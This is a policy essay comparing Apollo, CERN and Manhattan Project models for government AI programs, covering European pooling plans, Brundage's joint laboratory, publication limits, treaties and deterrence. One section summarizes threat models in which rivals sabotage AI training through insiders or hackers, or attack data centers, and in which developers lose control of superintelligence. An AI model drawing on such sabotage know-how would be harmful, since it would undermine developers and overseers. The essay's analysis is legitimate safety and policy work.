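The race to the Moon was relatively safe because the Soviet Union lost prestige when Americans landed but became no easier to attack. The early rockets were converted missiles, but the landing itself didn't threaten anyone. If a country feared that its rival would soon have a decisive advantage in cyberattacks or weapons design, it would have much more reason to panic, whether or not the rival talked about exploration.

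### The missing finish line

Everyone could see when the Moon race was over. *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?*, an opinion article in India's *Mint*, argues that a real race needs a definite finish line, a big reward for crossing it first, and no such reward for those who finish later, and that AI meets none of these conditions.

People have proposed many finish lines for AI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The later "coffee test" requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. Companies increasingly claim to have reached AGI, though there is still no agreed definition of it.

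A better definition of AGI might not help much. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even if everyone agreed on a definition, a company's announcement that it had met it would change nothing for businesses or policymakers. NASA knew right away that its crew had landed on the Moon, but the essay concludes that we could only tell in retrospect whether a system had been AGI, because the effects of an AI system depend heavily on how people use it.

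In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares AI models to cars. Whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers but to almost no one else. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough. Lomasky (2025), in *America's AI Race*, also sees advantages in being first but says that AI, unlike the space race, is not "winner-take-all".

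The Mint article takes the argument from self-improving AI seriously, but says it holds only if the improvements come faster than they leak to rivals and don't run into diminishing returns. Even then, self-improvement would make a poor Apollo goal, because the public might not be able to tell when anyone had achieved it.

This objection damages the name more than the program. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings victory by existing, so they don't need a finish line. The government could also choose its own finish line. In an opinion article, *The AI Race America Needs to Win*, Senator Kelly (2026) says it "must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". That is a good reason to have a program, but it gives no date and no way to tell when the country has succeeded. Few people would compare a promise to cut waiting times at public clinics by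 a third within five years to the Moon landing, but it would be easier to check.

A public deadline can also be dangerous. In 1963 a new NASA manager, George Mueller, calculated that the first landing might slip to 1971, so he cut the planned uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V rocket from six to three. NASA flew only two, and the gamble worked. But in January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Flight controller Gene Kranz told his team that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and had ignored problems they saw every day. *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?* (Haigh, 2019) quotes his speech as a warning about fixed deadlines. People who want safety tests to decide when an AI system is ready may be better off without a public deadline.

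### What Apollo left behind

Haigh, a historian of computing, wrote his essay after hearing a talk by Astro Teller, whose title at Google's research company X was "Captain of Moonshots". Teller told his teams to begin each project by trying to prove that it couldn't work, and he dropped a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million. NASA did the opposite, accepting a fixed goal and a fixed date when its astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space, and then spending whatever was necessary. Haigh describes the result as "something absurdly expensive and difficult" that NASA did once and then repeated a few times. He thinks nothing practical or profitable deserves to be called a moonshot.

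By that definition, Chessen and Martell's program isn't a moonshot, because they want AI to become useful and ordinary. A better model for it, from Haigh's essay, is the ARPANET, the government computer network that grew into the internet. It went live a few months after the first Moon landing, and by the time Apollo officially ended, it had received less than a thousandth as much money. The network was useful immediately and kept changing to suit its users. By 2019, about half the world's population was online.

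Chessen and Martell can fairly point to some of Apollo's benefits. Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 with an Apollo-related scholarship. Haigh agrees that the program helped create the market for microchips. Each guidance computer used about 5,000 of them, and this demand helped cut the price of a chip from about $1,000 to about $20. But he thinks the National Science Foundation, which funds research, would have done more for technology with a quarter of the money, though he doubts that politicians would ever have made that choice.

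Their claim that Apollo helped start the commercial launch industry is harder to defend. An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argues that Apollo delayed it. In its hurry, NASA put aside rocket planes, which might have led to reusable spacecraft, and adapted missiles that could fly only once. It also adopted a centralized command structure like the Manhattan Project's. Vice President Johnson spread its facilities across the South to create industry there, so after the Moon landings members of Congress protected the jobs even when the rockets made little sense. According to the essay, private launch companies benefited when the government moved away from the Apollo model in 2010 and decided to buy rides to orbit from them.

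The essay clearly favors private enterprise, which may make it too hard on NASA. But Haigh, who regrets that the United States cut back on public research, also concludes that Apollo was an economic dead end. Their agreement, despite different views of what government should do, makes the conclusion more convincing.

A hurried AI program could make a similar mistake by putting all its money into today's language models because they are ready now. To avoid this, Chessen and Martell would also fund other approaches, which makes their plan wiser in this respect than the original Apollo program.

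### Which parts depend on the name

Most of what Chessen and Martell want, including civilian control, open budgets, safety tests and help for small businesses, would work under any name. The program could do all of this and still be as boring as the agricultural extension offices it partly copies, which may be a good sign for something that has to last for decades.

The name matters more for claims about how people will react. Supporters of the Apollo name expect it to make China feel less threatened and Americans less suspicious. But Americans could also judge the program by whether they can see its budget and complain about its results, and China could judge it by who gets the best models. The name could help at first, before there is much else to judge, but the benefit would last only if the program matched the name.

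A government can also use the Apollo name without funding a program of that size. Haigh notes that several presidents have ordered new journeys to the Moon or Mars without providing anything like Apollo's budget. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials compared the scale of the Genesis Mission, the administration's AI-for-science program, to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. In July 2026 the White House put the new federal commitments at more than $5 billion (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*). Even if agencies spent it all in one year, that would be about a twentieth of the yearly sum Chessen and Martell have in mind.

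Kennedy considered presenting Apollo as a national security program. In a September 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), he told Webb that space had lost much of its glamour and that Congress would attack the cost. Unless the Russians did something spectacular, he said, the only defense was to put "a national security rather than a prestige label on this". Webb asked whether he wanted to put a military man in charge, and Kennedy said not now. He was thinking about the next election and wanted to keep the same rockets and goal. A president defending an expensive AI program against budget cuts could easily relabel it for the same reasons, and China would also hear the new label.

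## The case for a CERN

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were national efforts to get ahead of a rival. CERN belongs to many countries, which makes it an attractive name for people who want governments to cooperate on AI. They use it for two different programs. One would pool European money so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China. The other would bring leading companies and rival countries into a single laboratory before anyone builds AGI. CERN's own AI work is separate from these proposals. In October 2026, it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to develop a model of particle collisions for physicists.

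### Pooling European money

Thousands of European AI researchers have been asking for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years, according to *The European Commission is playing with words*, by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens. Hoos and Irgens are chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the idea, proposing a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN" (The Next Web, 2024).

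She gave few details, and that September a Brussels think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, tried to supply them. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues blamed Europe's weak position on a lack of scale. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, mostly of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year. The Commission planned to spend €800 million on new AI infrastructure over three years, while Microsoft was spending $19 billion on data centers every quarter. Sixteen member states were working together to train models in their own languages, with less than €100 million between them.

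Juijn and colleagues proposed buying 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and putting them on at most five campuses. They estimated the cost at €31.5 billion over three years: €13 billion for the chips, €5 billion to connect them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, and the rest for energy and operations. That comes to about €10.5 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN's members pay. Chips have to exchange data quickly while they train a model, so giving every country its own share would waste much of the money. If the research failed, the institute could rent the chips to companies and universities.

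The institute would run three to ten research programs on approaches that companies neglect, all aimed at making AI trustworthy. It wouldn't copy the American companies, which have better equipment and years of private know-how. One program might try to build systems with mathematical proofs that they stay within set limits. Another might study the patterns inside a model that produce its behavior, which takes a lot of computing power. Juijn and colleagues think companies copy one another and choose the easiest approach, while a public laboratory can try things that may not work. This is a good reason to spend public money, and Chessen and Martell gave a similar one for their Apollo program.

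The economic argument is that Europe takes a risk by depending on foreign AI. Apple and Meta had already kept some AI products out of the EU, and Juijn and colleagues compare losing access to advanced AI with losing access to electricity in the last century. They also don't want Europe to run its power grids on foreign models it can't inspect.

Their budget was meant to make the institute competitive by 2026. American companies have since raised their spending to hundreds of billions of dollars, so the same money would now leave Europe much further behind. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's follow-up, warned against defeatism about such sums. It pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done well with modest resources, and argued that new training methods had given latecomers an opening. The small gap between the best Chinese and American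 models, despite much lower private investment in China, gives this argument some support. But the Chinese government also spends on AI, and DeepSeek already had its engineers, whereas the European institute would have to persuade researchers to leave companies that offer some of them millions of dollars in shares.

A CERN for AI would also have to move quickly. Konrad Seifert, who supports the plan, counts almost four and a half years between the speech that first proposed CERN, in December 1949, and the last ratification of its treaty. An AI laboratory that took as long would open with a plan for chips several generations old. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid a new treaty by using a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that already exists in EU law. A board of member countries would control it, and two independent expert boards would check whether it was keeping to its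 mission and releasing its systems responsibly. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

### Whether Europe's version deserves the name

In February 2025 von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission later described two of its programs as similar to a CERN of AI: the AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and AI for Science, mostly a set of grant competitions within Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. Hoos and Irgens replied that neither looks anything like CERN. They accuse the Commission of taking a popular idea, diluting it and "repackaging" it as the real thing. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Hoos and Irgens's article to 6 February 2026 and traces its principles to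 a report that CAIRNE published in December 2025.

They argue that CERN succeeded because of six features:

- an international treaty created it;
- it takes only public money and is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies like the Commission;
- each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing council;
- the treaty secures its funding for decades;
- it concentrates people and equipment in one place;
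- visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

The supercomputers and grants fail this test, because supercomputers in several countries don't concentrate anything and grants last only as long as the EU's research budget. An earlier proposal from the Commission's scientific advisers had a similar weakness. They recommended a "CERN for AI" to give academics more computing power, but called it the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, and Science|Business reported complaints that it was too narrow, too spread out and had no concrete budget. Il Sole 24 Ore, covering a later appeal from scientists in Bologna, wrote that no attempt so far has had a headquarters, a common budget and a single system of governance.

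The think tank's plan doesn't match CERN either. It would concentrate people and chips, but it would be a body under EU law and would take money from companies. Juijn and colleagues had practical reasons for this. The EU's research budget, Horizon Europe, is about €95 billion for seven years, so governments couldn't find €30–35 billion within it. They would have to borrow together, as they did during the pandemic, or ask companies to contribute. Unlike CERN, which has never had to pay for itself, the institute would then have to earn money by licensing its inventions and charging for access to its models, with the member countries as shareholders.

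Hoos and Irgens have the stronger claim to the name CERN, but the think tank has the more detailed plan. Companies that put in money will expect products, and some may press the institute to move faster than is safe, as Juijn and colleagues admit. But if a treaty excluded companies, its supporters would have to persuade national governments to pay for everything for decades, when those governments haven't yet paid for much smaller versions. Both plans are also meant to make Europe more independent of American technology companies, so an American official could reasonably see either one as a competitor.

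### One laboratory for the final steps

Demis Hassabis once compared DeepMind to the Apollo program, but he now talks about CERN when he describes the final steps toward AGI. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other large AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he said. He said he had always hoped that as AGI came close, the best minds in the world would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" at an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what people want from the technology. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer from Robert Wright's newsletter.

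Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright remarked that the offer was easy to make, since nobody expects the other companies to agree. The offer does commit Hassabis to nothing, but it shows that the head of a leading AI laboratory thinks companies shouldn't take the last steps in competition with one another.

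Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has worked out a version in more detail. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a civilian project that a few companies and countries would start and others would join, until it became the leading developer of advanced AI. It would have four stages, which would overlap in practice:

1. The members design and build chips and data centers that even the best-equipped spies can't steal from or tamper with.
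2. They pool their safety research, test one another's systems, and agree how much risk to accept at each step.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, mostly through weaker versions of the system.

Brundage thinks everyone will bear the risks of superhuman AI, so everyone deserves a share of what it produces. On this view, superhuman AI shouldn't be left to a company that answers to shareholders or a government that answers to one country. He also thinks the current arrangement wastes talent, because the best security engineer in the world can help only one company, and it may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

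He also argues that the project could slow down for safety. Like Aschenbrenner, he wants a lead large enough to allow this, but his project would get it by absorbing its competitors. If most of the leading companies were part of it, the project could stop for a year to fix a problem without anyone overtaking it.

Much depends on which countries stay outside a CERN for AI, and China is the obvious difficulty. Brundage would begin with the United States, its closest intelligence allies and countries that are essential to making chips, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks the project couldn't put off the question of China for long. If China stayed out, he expects the project to do better with the same number of chips because it would draw on talent from around the world, though he admits this is speculative. The name "CERN" might not reassure a Chinese government that saw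 the United States and its allies pooling all their AI research.

Brundage suggests starting with small matching commitments. One company could commit 1% of its computing power, a second could do the same, and the first could then raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. No company would have to take a large risk alone, and each could test its partners before trusting them with anything important.

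### Why nobody has a detailed plan

After the lecture, a student asked Brundage why the idea was controversial. He answered that it might go against some people's interests, but later decided that this was wrong. He now thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that deals with natural doubts about feasibility and with the incentives of companies and countries. His own sketch leaves out how companies would make money from what they built together. He calls military use one of the hardest parts, and although his definition excludes it, he wonders whether the project should allow defensive military work.

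Brundage isn't sure he wants to keep using the name "CERN for AI". He slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI" because CERN suggests global and civilian aims, while the Manhattan Project suggests national and military ones, and he believes the way people first frame a technology can affect how it develops. But he expects serious versions of the two projects to have a lot in common, especially in security.

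A detailed plan would help, but Hassabis named a more basic problem, which is trust. The plan could specify every voting rule and profit share and still fail because the American and Chinese governments didn't trust each other to obey them. The most useful details would therefore be about verification, meaning ways for a government to check what the others are doing without seeing all their secrets. Brundage acknowledges how little trust there is and wants more research on verification.

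### What the laboratory would publish

CERN's Convention requires it to make its results public. This works well for particle physics because people can't do much harm with knowledge of a new particle. Publishing model weights is riskier because anyone who copies them may be able to retrain the model to do things its makers tried to prevent. Brundage supports wide access, but he points out that open release "cannot be undone". If a laboratory published a model and later learned that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the laboratory could not recall the copies.

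This matters less for some European proposals than for others. In EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), Europe's intergovernmental research organizations ask that an AI Research Council keep its research transparent. That is a reasonable rule for an institute that mainly helps scientists use AI. An institute that trains general-purpose models at the frontier would need exceptions, and the proposals differ in how many they allow.

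| | What it would share | What it would keep closed |
|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues | Most research and data sets, and models that pose little risk | Models past a set level of risk, the most valuable algorithms, some defense work and reports of AI threats |
| Brundage | The project's rules and risk limits, safety research, and perhaps weaker models | The weights of the most capable models, and some technical insights |
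| Future of Life Institute | Advanced models, under an inspectorate's supervision | Frontier training, all of it in one facility |

Juijn and colleagues would divide the institute into two tiers, using RAND's security levels for AI companies. These run from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most determined attacks by the best-equipped intelligence agencies. Most research would stay in an open tier at SL1 or SL2, while anything dangerous or especially valuable would go in a closed tier at SL3 or SL4. In 2024 they judged that existing models were probably safe to release, so the closed tier could start small. If companies kept publishing frontier models without serious harm, the institute could build on those instead of training its own. If evidence appeared that new models could help people make weapons, the institute would train its own in secret.

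This compromise, though it sounds sensible, changes what members get for their money. Governments would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards to see results from the closed tier, and countries that joined later might also have to pass tests on the rule of law. A small country could pay its share for years and still not qualify to see the most important work. CERN's Convention doesn't allow CERN to keep its findings from members, though each member may keep its own security secrets.

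Brundage wants much stronger protection, SL5, before the project pools its best research, because otherwise it would gather the world's most dangerous technology in one place for spies to steal. Juijn and colleagues mention SL5 only as something the institute might need later. Reaching SL5 first seems safer for any model that is too dangerous to publish, because such a model would attract attackers that SL3 and SL4 aren't designed to stop. But Brundage also says that today's AI data centers are either large or secure, never both, so a laboratory that waited for SL5 would start late.

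He tries to preserve openness while keeping the weights secret. The public would know who could use the system, who could change its goals and how much risk the members had agreed to take. Outside scientists could study the most capable models on site or through a restricted connection, without getting a copy. He thinks too much secrecy would weaken security, because fewer people would find the flaws, and would make other countries suspect a race.

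The distinction works for weights, but not as well for ideas. If everyone in the project knew all its technical tricks, one defector could take them to a competitor. Brundage therefore suggests trying internal divisions, so that each team knows only part of the method, much as the Manhattan Project did with its workers. He admits that this might make it impossible to earn outsiders' trust, in which case the project would have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else.

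Neither plan keeps CERN's rule that the laboratory must publish its results, and Hoos and Irgens don't include publication among their six features either. These proposals take shared money and shared control from CERN, and Brundage adds public scrutiny of how the members use that control. A supporter could fairly say that these features matter more than publication when the result is dangerous. But people who like the name because they associate CERN with open science would get something more guarded.

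### Whether a treaty should come first

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes think governments need a treaty that limits dangerous AI and inspectors to enforce it, and that both programs distract from this. A European laboratory would add one more developer to the race, probably slightly behind the leaders, and no company would have to use its safety discoveries. A worldwide laboratory could replace the race, but only if rival companies and governments agreed to merge their work. Agreeing on limits should be easier, since countries can promise not to do something without sharing their best technology. These critics think the world lacks enforcement and political will rather than research, and they prefer the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

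The *Red Lines* campaign, launched during the UN General Assembly's 80th session, asks governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Such limits are easier to explain than a new laboratory, and they would apply to the companies that are ahead now.

A treaty that goes further than red lines would take time, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out one in detail, concedes that governments won't adopt it "tomorrow", and proposes reaching the full agreement in stages. It also lists the drawbacks: the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It accepts these drawbacks on the grounds that a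 race to superintelligence would be worse.

The best reply is that a laboratory could give countries a reason to sign a treaty. The Future of Life Institute (2024) described a plan in which an international agency would monitor computing power, and only countries that accepted verifiable safety rules could import large numbers of advanced chips. A CERN for AI would do all the frontier training in one place and share its models under the agency's supervision, so countries that gave up their own frontier programs would get access to those models in return. Brundage also thinks developing countries would need a serious promise of benefits before they joined, because they fear being shut out of AI altogether.

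A joint laboratory and inspectors would also use some of the same tools. The first stage of Brundage's plan includes chips that report their location and show signs of tampering, which both would need equally. That work would be useful even if the laboratory never opened. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that Europe develop a CERN for AI and verification technology at the same time, and offer itself as an international broker. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, would put research first, and criticizes a 2024 Senate plan for paying more attention to rules that help innovation than to investment in studying AI's risks.

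But the Future of Life Institute's plan works only if the controls on chips work. Without them, a country could join the laboratory, learn what it could and train a more powerful model at home. *We can prevent AI disaster* describes a stricter version, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organization in the world legally allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Someone would have to enforce the ban on everyone else before that monopoly had any effect. Supporters of a worldwide CERN can answer the charge that it is a distraction, but they probably have to accept that inspectors must be in place first.

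The objection applies to only part of the case for the European program. It is a good reply to the claim that a European laboratory would make the world safe, since nothing in the plan slows down the leading companies. It doesn't answer the economic argument, because a treaty on dangerous AI wouldn't give European hospitals and power companies a supplier they could trust. Juijn and colleagues make both arguments, and the economic one is easier to defend.

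## The view that the program matters more than its name

Miles Brundage expects a serious CERN for AI and a serious Manhattan Project to have a lot in common. Some writers on national security go further. They think a rival government will decide whether to invest, negotiate or attack based on what an American program could do to it, whatever the program is called.

### Why a powerful program could provoke an attack

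Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this argument in the most detail in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is the Scale AI founder who bought the newspaper ad saying that America must win the "AI War". The three begin with strategic monopoly, one state's sole control of an AI capability strong enough to let it dominate the others. For example, an AI system might find every hidden nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher. A state with that system could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, so the rival could no longer deter an attack by threatening to strike back.

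The rival has reason to fear the program whether it succeeds or fails. If the developers build superintelligence and keep control of it, their government may use it to dominate everyone else. If they lose control of it, the system endangers every country, so the rival has reason to worry even if it doubts American competence.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rival to sabotage the program rather than wait. It would start by spying, and then insiders or hackers could secretly interfere with training so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to damage Iran's uranium enrichment. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack a data center's cooling systems or power plants, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think defense is impractical. Building a data center underground could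 take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They call the resulting standoff, in which no state can count on gaining a monopoly because the others can sabotage its attempt, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These people assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If Chinese leaders share these assumptions, they must see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their country's existence. They might then prefer a limited attack on data centers and chip factories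 to permanent defeat.

Katzke and Futerman describe three situations in which the United States could avoid this danger, and find a problem with each:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race against.
- The United States might hide its progress, but it would struggle to conceal the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers.
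- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

A better name doesn't appear on the list.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, also expects a US national project to alarm other countries. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it rates the risk of war as high for such a project, and as medium if the government mostly leaves AI to companies, as it does now. One failure it imagines is Russia threatening nuclear war if the Americans try to have AI systems rapidly improve AI. It also expects the government's role to grow in stages. Officials might begin by helping companies with security, then form a partnership with them, and only later aim for military dominance. A rival would have to judge where a modest program was heading, and could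 learn little about that from a name chosen at the beginning.

### Whether the argument depends on the name

This reasoning doesn't depend on the word "Manhattan". Hendrycks and colleagues treat a Manhattan Project and a CERN for AI as two versions of one strategy, because both would put the most advanced AI in a single project. They also think several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already underway, funded by large corporations. On their view, a program could alarm China even if it had no official name.

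They don't show that a CERN would provoke the same reaction, though. Their detailed objections are to an American project that dictates terms to everyone else. A laboratory would threaten China much less if China had a vote in it, but an American project called CERN wouldn't give it one.

Hendrycks and colleagues' own description of the commission's plan fits poorly with the view that names don't matter. They write that the plan would "channel AI chips into a U.S. desert compound" and that its stated goal is a strategic monopoly. The commission's recommendation mentions neither, and would pay companies to do the work. The description may also draw on Aschenbrenner's essays, but the desert compound sounds most like Los Alamos. If American experts fill in the details of a plan from its name, foreign officials who know less about Washington could easily do the same.

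A rival also acts on what it believes, which may be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and they warn that "rumors alone can spark fears". If a rumor can do this, a name probably can too. Katzke and Futerman think some advocates of an American lead have already given China and Russia reason to worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A rival can learn much more from that statement than from a name, because it describes what the writer wants to do with the technology, though it is still a statement and not an action.

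Much therefore depends on how clearly the rival can see the program itself. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic. They think countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious. They want rivals to inspect each other's facilities, partly so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. They also hope that AI inspectors could one day check a site's code and report whether it was following the rules without revealing secrets.

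The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists some signs a government could look for, including chip purchases, new data centers, and experts who vanish from public life or stop publishing. It also asks whether the load on a nearby power grid could show that a data center was training a model. But it points out that many American preparations for a race, such as export controls on chips and better protection for model weights, would also help countries enforce a worldwide halt to dangerous AI. A Chinese analyst who saw only these preparations couldn't tell whether the Americans were planning a race or a halt. The Americans' stated purpose has the most influence when their actions fit more than one explanation.

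### An invented example

A made-up example illustrates how much a name could matter. Suppose an official in a rival country thinks there is a 30% chance that a new American program seeks a strategic monopoly, which is odds of 3 to 7. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the program seeks a monopoly to how likely it is if the program doesn't.

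She first learns the program's name. Suppose governments that want a monopoly are twice as likely as others to choose "Manhattan". That name raises her odds that this government wants one from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%. If they are half as likely to choose "CERN", that name lowers her odds to 3:14, or about 18%.

Then she learns that the program has built a closed site, which is six times as likely if it seeks a monopoly. The odds that it seeks one rise to 36 to 7 for "Manhattan" and 18 to 14 for "CERN". The last row of the table shows the odds if she had instead learned that foreign inspectors had found no dangerous training, a report that is ten times as likely if the program doesn't seek a monopoly.

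| What the official learns | With no name | With "Manhattan" | With "CERN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| The program has built a closed site | 72% | 84% | 56% |
| Inspectors find no dangerous training | 4% | 8% | 2% |

An official who hears "CERN" and then finds a closed site ends up more worried than one who hears "Manhattan" and learns nothing more. A good inspection report leaves her fairly calm whichever name she heard. But on these numbers the name still matters, because the two estimates differ by 28 percentage points even after the closed site. If her government would approve sabotage at an estimate of 70%, the name would determine whether it did.

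This calculation assumes that a closed site is equally strong evidence under either name, which is probably wrong. People expect anything called a Manhattan Project to have a closed site, so finding one should add less than a factor of six. Finding one at a "CERN" would be more surprising and should add more, which would bring the two estimates closer together. But the effect might be weaker for AI than for physics, because the proposals for a CERN for AI already include closed areas.

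### Why a freely chosen name tells a rival little

The factors of two and one half probably also overstate the evidence a name provides. A name is evidence only if the two kinds of government choose it at different rates. Calling a program a CERN commits a government to nothing, and a government that wants a monopoly has more to gain from a reassuring name because it has more to hide. Once officials know that "Manhattan" frightens rivals, those with the most alarming plans have the strongest reason to avoid it.

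Suppose monopoly-seekers are only 1.1 times as likely as other governments to say "Manhattan", and other governments are 1.1 times as likely as monopoly-seekers to say "CERN". The official's 30% estimate that a government seeks a monopoly rises to 32% if she hears "Manhattan" and falls to 28% if she hears "CERN". Learning of the closed site raises these to 74% and 70%. The choice of name changes her estimate by four points, while the site adds about 42.

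Americans have also used "Manhattan Project" for so many things that the name reveals little about any one of them. The Foundation for American Innovation calls "a Manhattan Project for X" a cliché of American politics but makes an exception for its own AI safety proposal. SCSP's *AI-for-Science* uses the name for a shared platform for scientific discovery. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses plans to speed up Army modernization and allow data centers on military bases. The research group Epoch AI uses the name mostly as a measure of size. Its *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* examines how much computing power the country could buy for 0.4% of GDP, about $122 billion a year, and leaves open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on companies. A foreign analyst who had read all four would know that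 someone using the name wanted something large or urgent, but not that they wanted a monopoly.

A harmless program might also choose a military label for domestic reasons, as Kennedy considered doing to protect Apollo's budget. A foreign government that took such a label literally would mistake a budget tactic for a military threat.

A reassuring name is probably even weaker evidence of a government's intentions than an alarming one. It helps every government that uses it, so rivals can learn almost nothing from it. An alarming name does a government harm abroad, so one that uses it must either not care much about frightening rivals or care more about winning support at home. The first possibility should worry a rival somewhat. A government can therefore probably lose trust by choosing a bad name more easily than it can gain trust by choosing a good one.

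Even a small change in belief could matter if the rival were already close to acting. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With those scores, a country does better to hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that the other will race, so a change of a few percentage points in that belief would rarely matter.

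But 0 seems a mild score for a country that fears losing its independence. If we change only that score to −50, the threshold drops to about 14%. A government that frightened would race on a slight suspicion, and a friendly name would have to counter fears already well above the threshold. The name would matter only to governments near their own threshold.

### When a name costs something

People who think names matter can reply that a president isn't free to choose any name and drop it later. A president who wants $100 billion for a Manhattan Project has to persuade Congress that there is an enemy to beat, and legislators who vote for it for that reason will keep asking whether the country is winning. The name would also affect who joins. An engineer who wants to beat China might sign up for a Manhattan Project, while a colleague who wants to share discoveries with the world might stay at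 a university.

If a later president wanted to admit Chinese scientists, the legislators, contractors and staff who had signed up for a race would resist. By then the name would have changed the program, and a rival would be right to take the name seriously. Rivals also hear the name before there are any buildings to photograph. A rival that starts its own crash program because of an alarming announcement may not cancel it when the American program turns out to be harmless.

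It's plausible that a name can bind a government, but there isn't much evidence that it does. Katzke and Futerman say that a public promise to cooperate is a "relatively weak commitment device", because a government that breaks it loses some credibility. A name is weaker than a promise, since it's unclear what would count as breaking it. Von der Leyen's talk of a CERN of AI didn't force the Commission to build a laboratory, whereas Kennedy had publicly committed to a deadline.

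If a name wins a program $100 billion, rivals will learn more about the program from the public vote on that money than from the name, unless the government hides the spending. The program probably also matters more than its name in recruiting. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, suggests in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that foreign researchers may grow nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant, and that some of the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for a government project. It thinks that sharing control with other countries would help with both problems. A friendly name might attract some of these researchers, but they would probably ask who was in charge before accepting a job.

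### Choosing a model for its structure

People who take this view still look to past programs, but usually for their rules rather than their reputation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends an organization that most people have never heard of. Intelsat was an international body that built and ran the first global communications satellite system. Kennedy announced the plan for such a system in the same speech to Congress that proposed the Moon landing. Its satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the landing.

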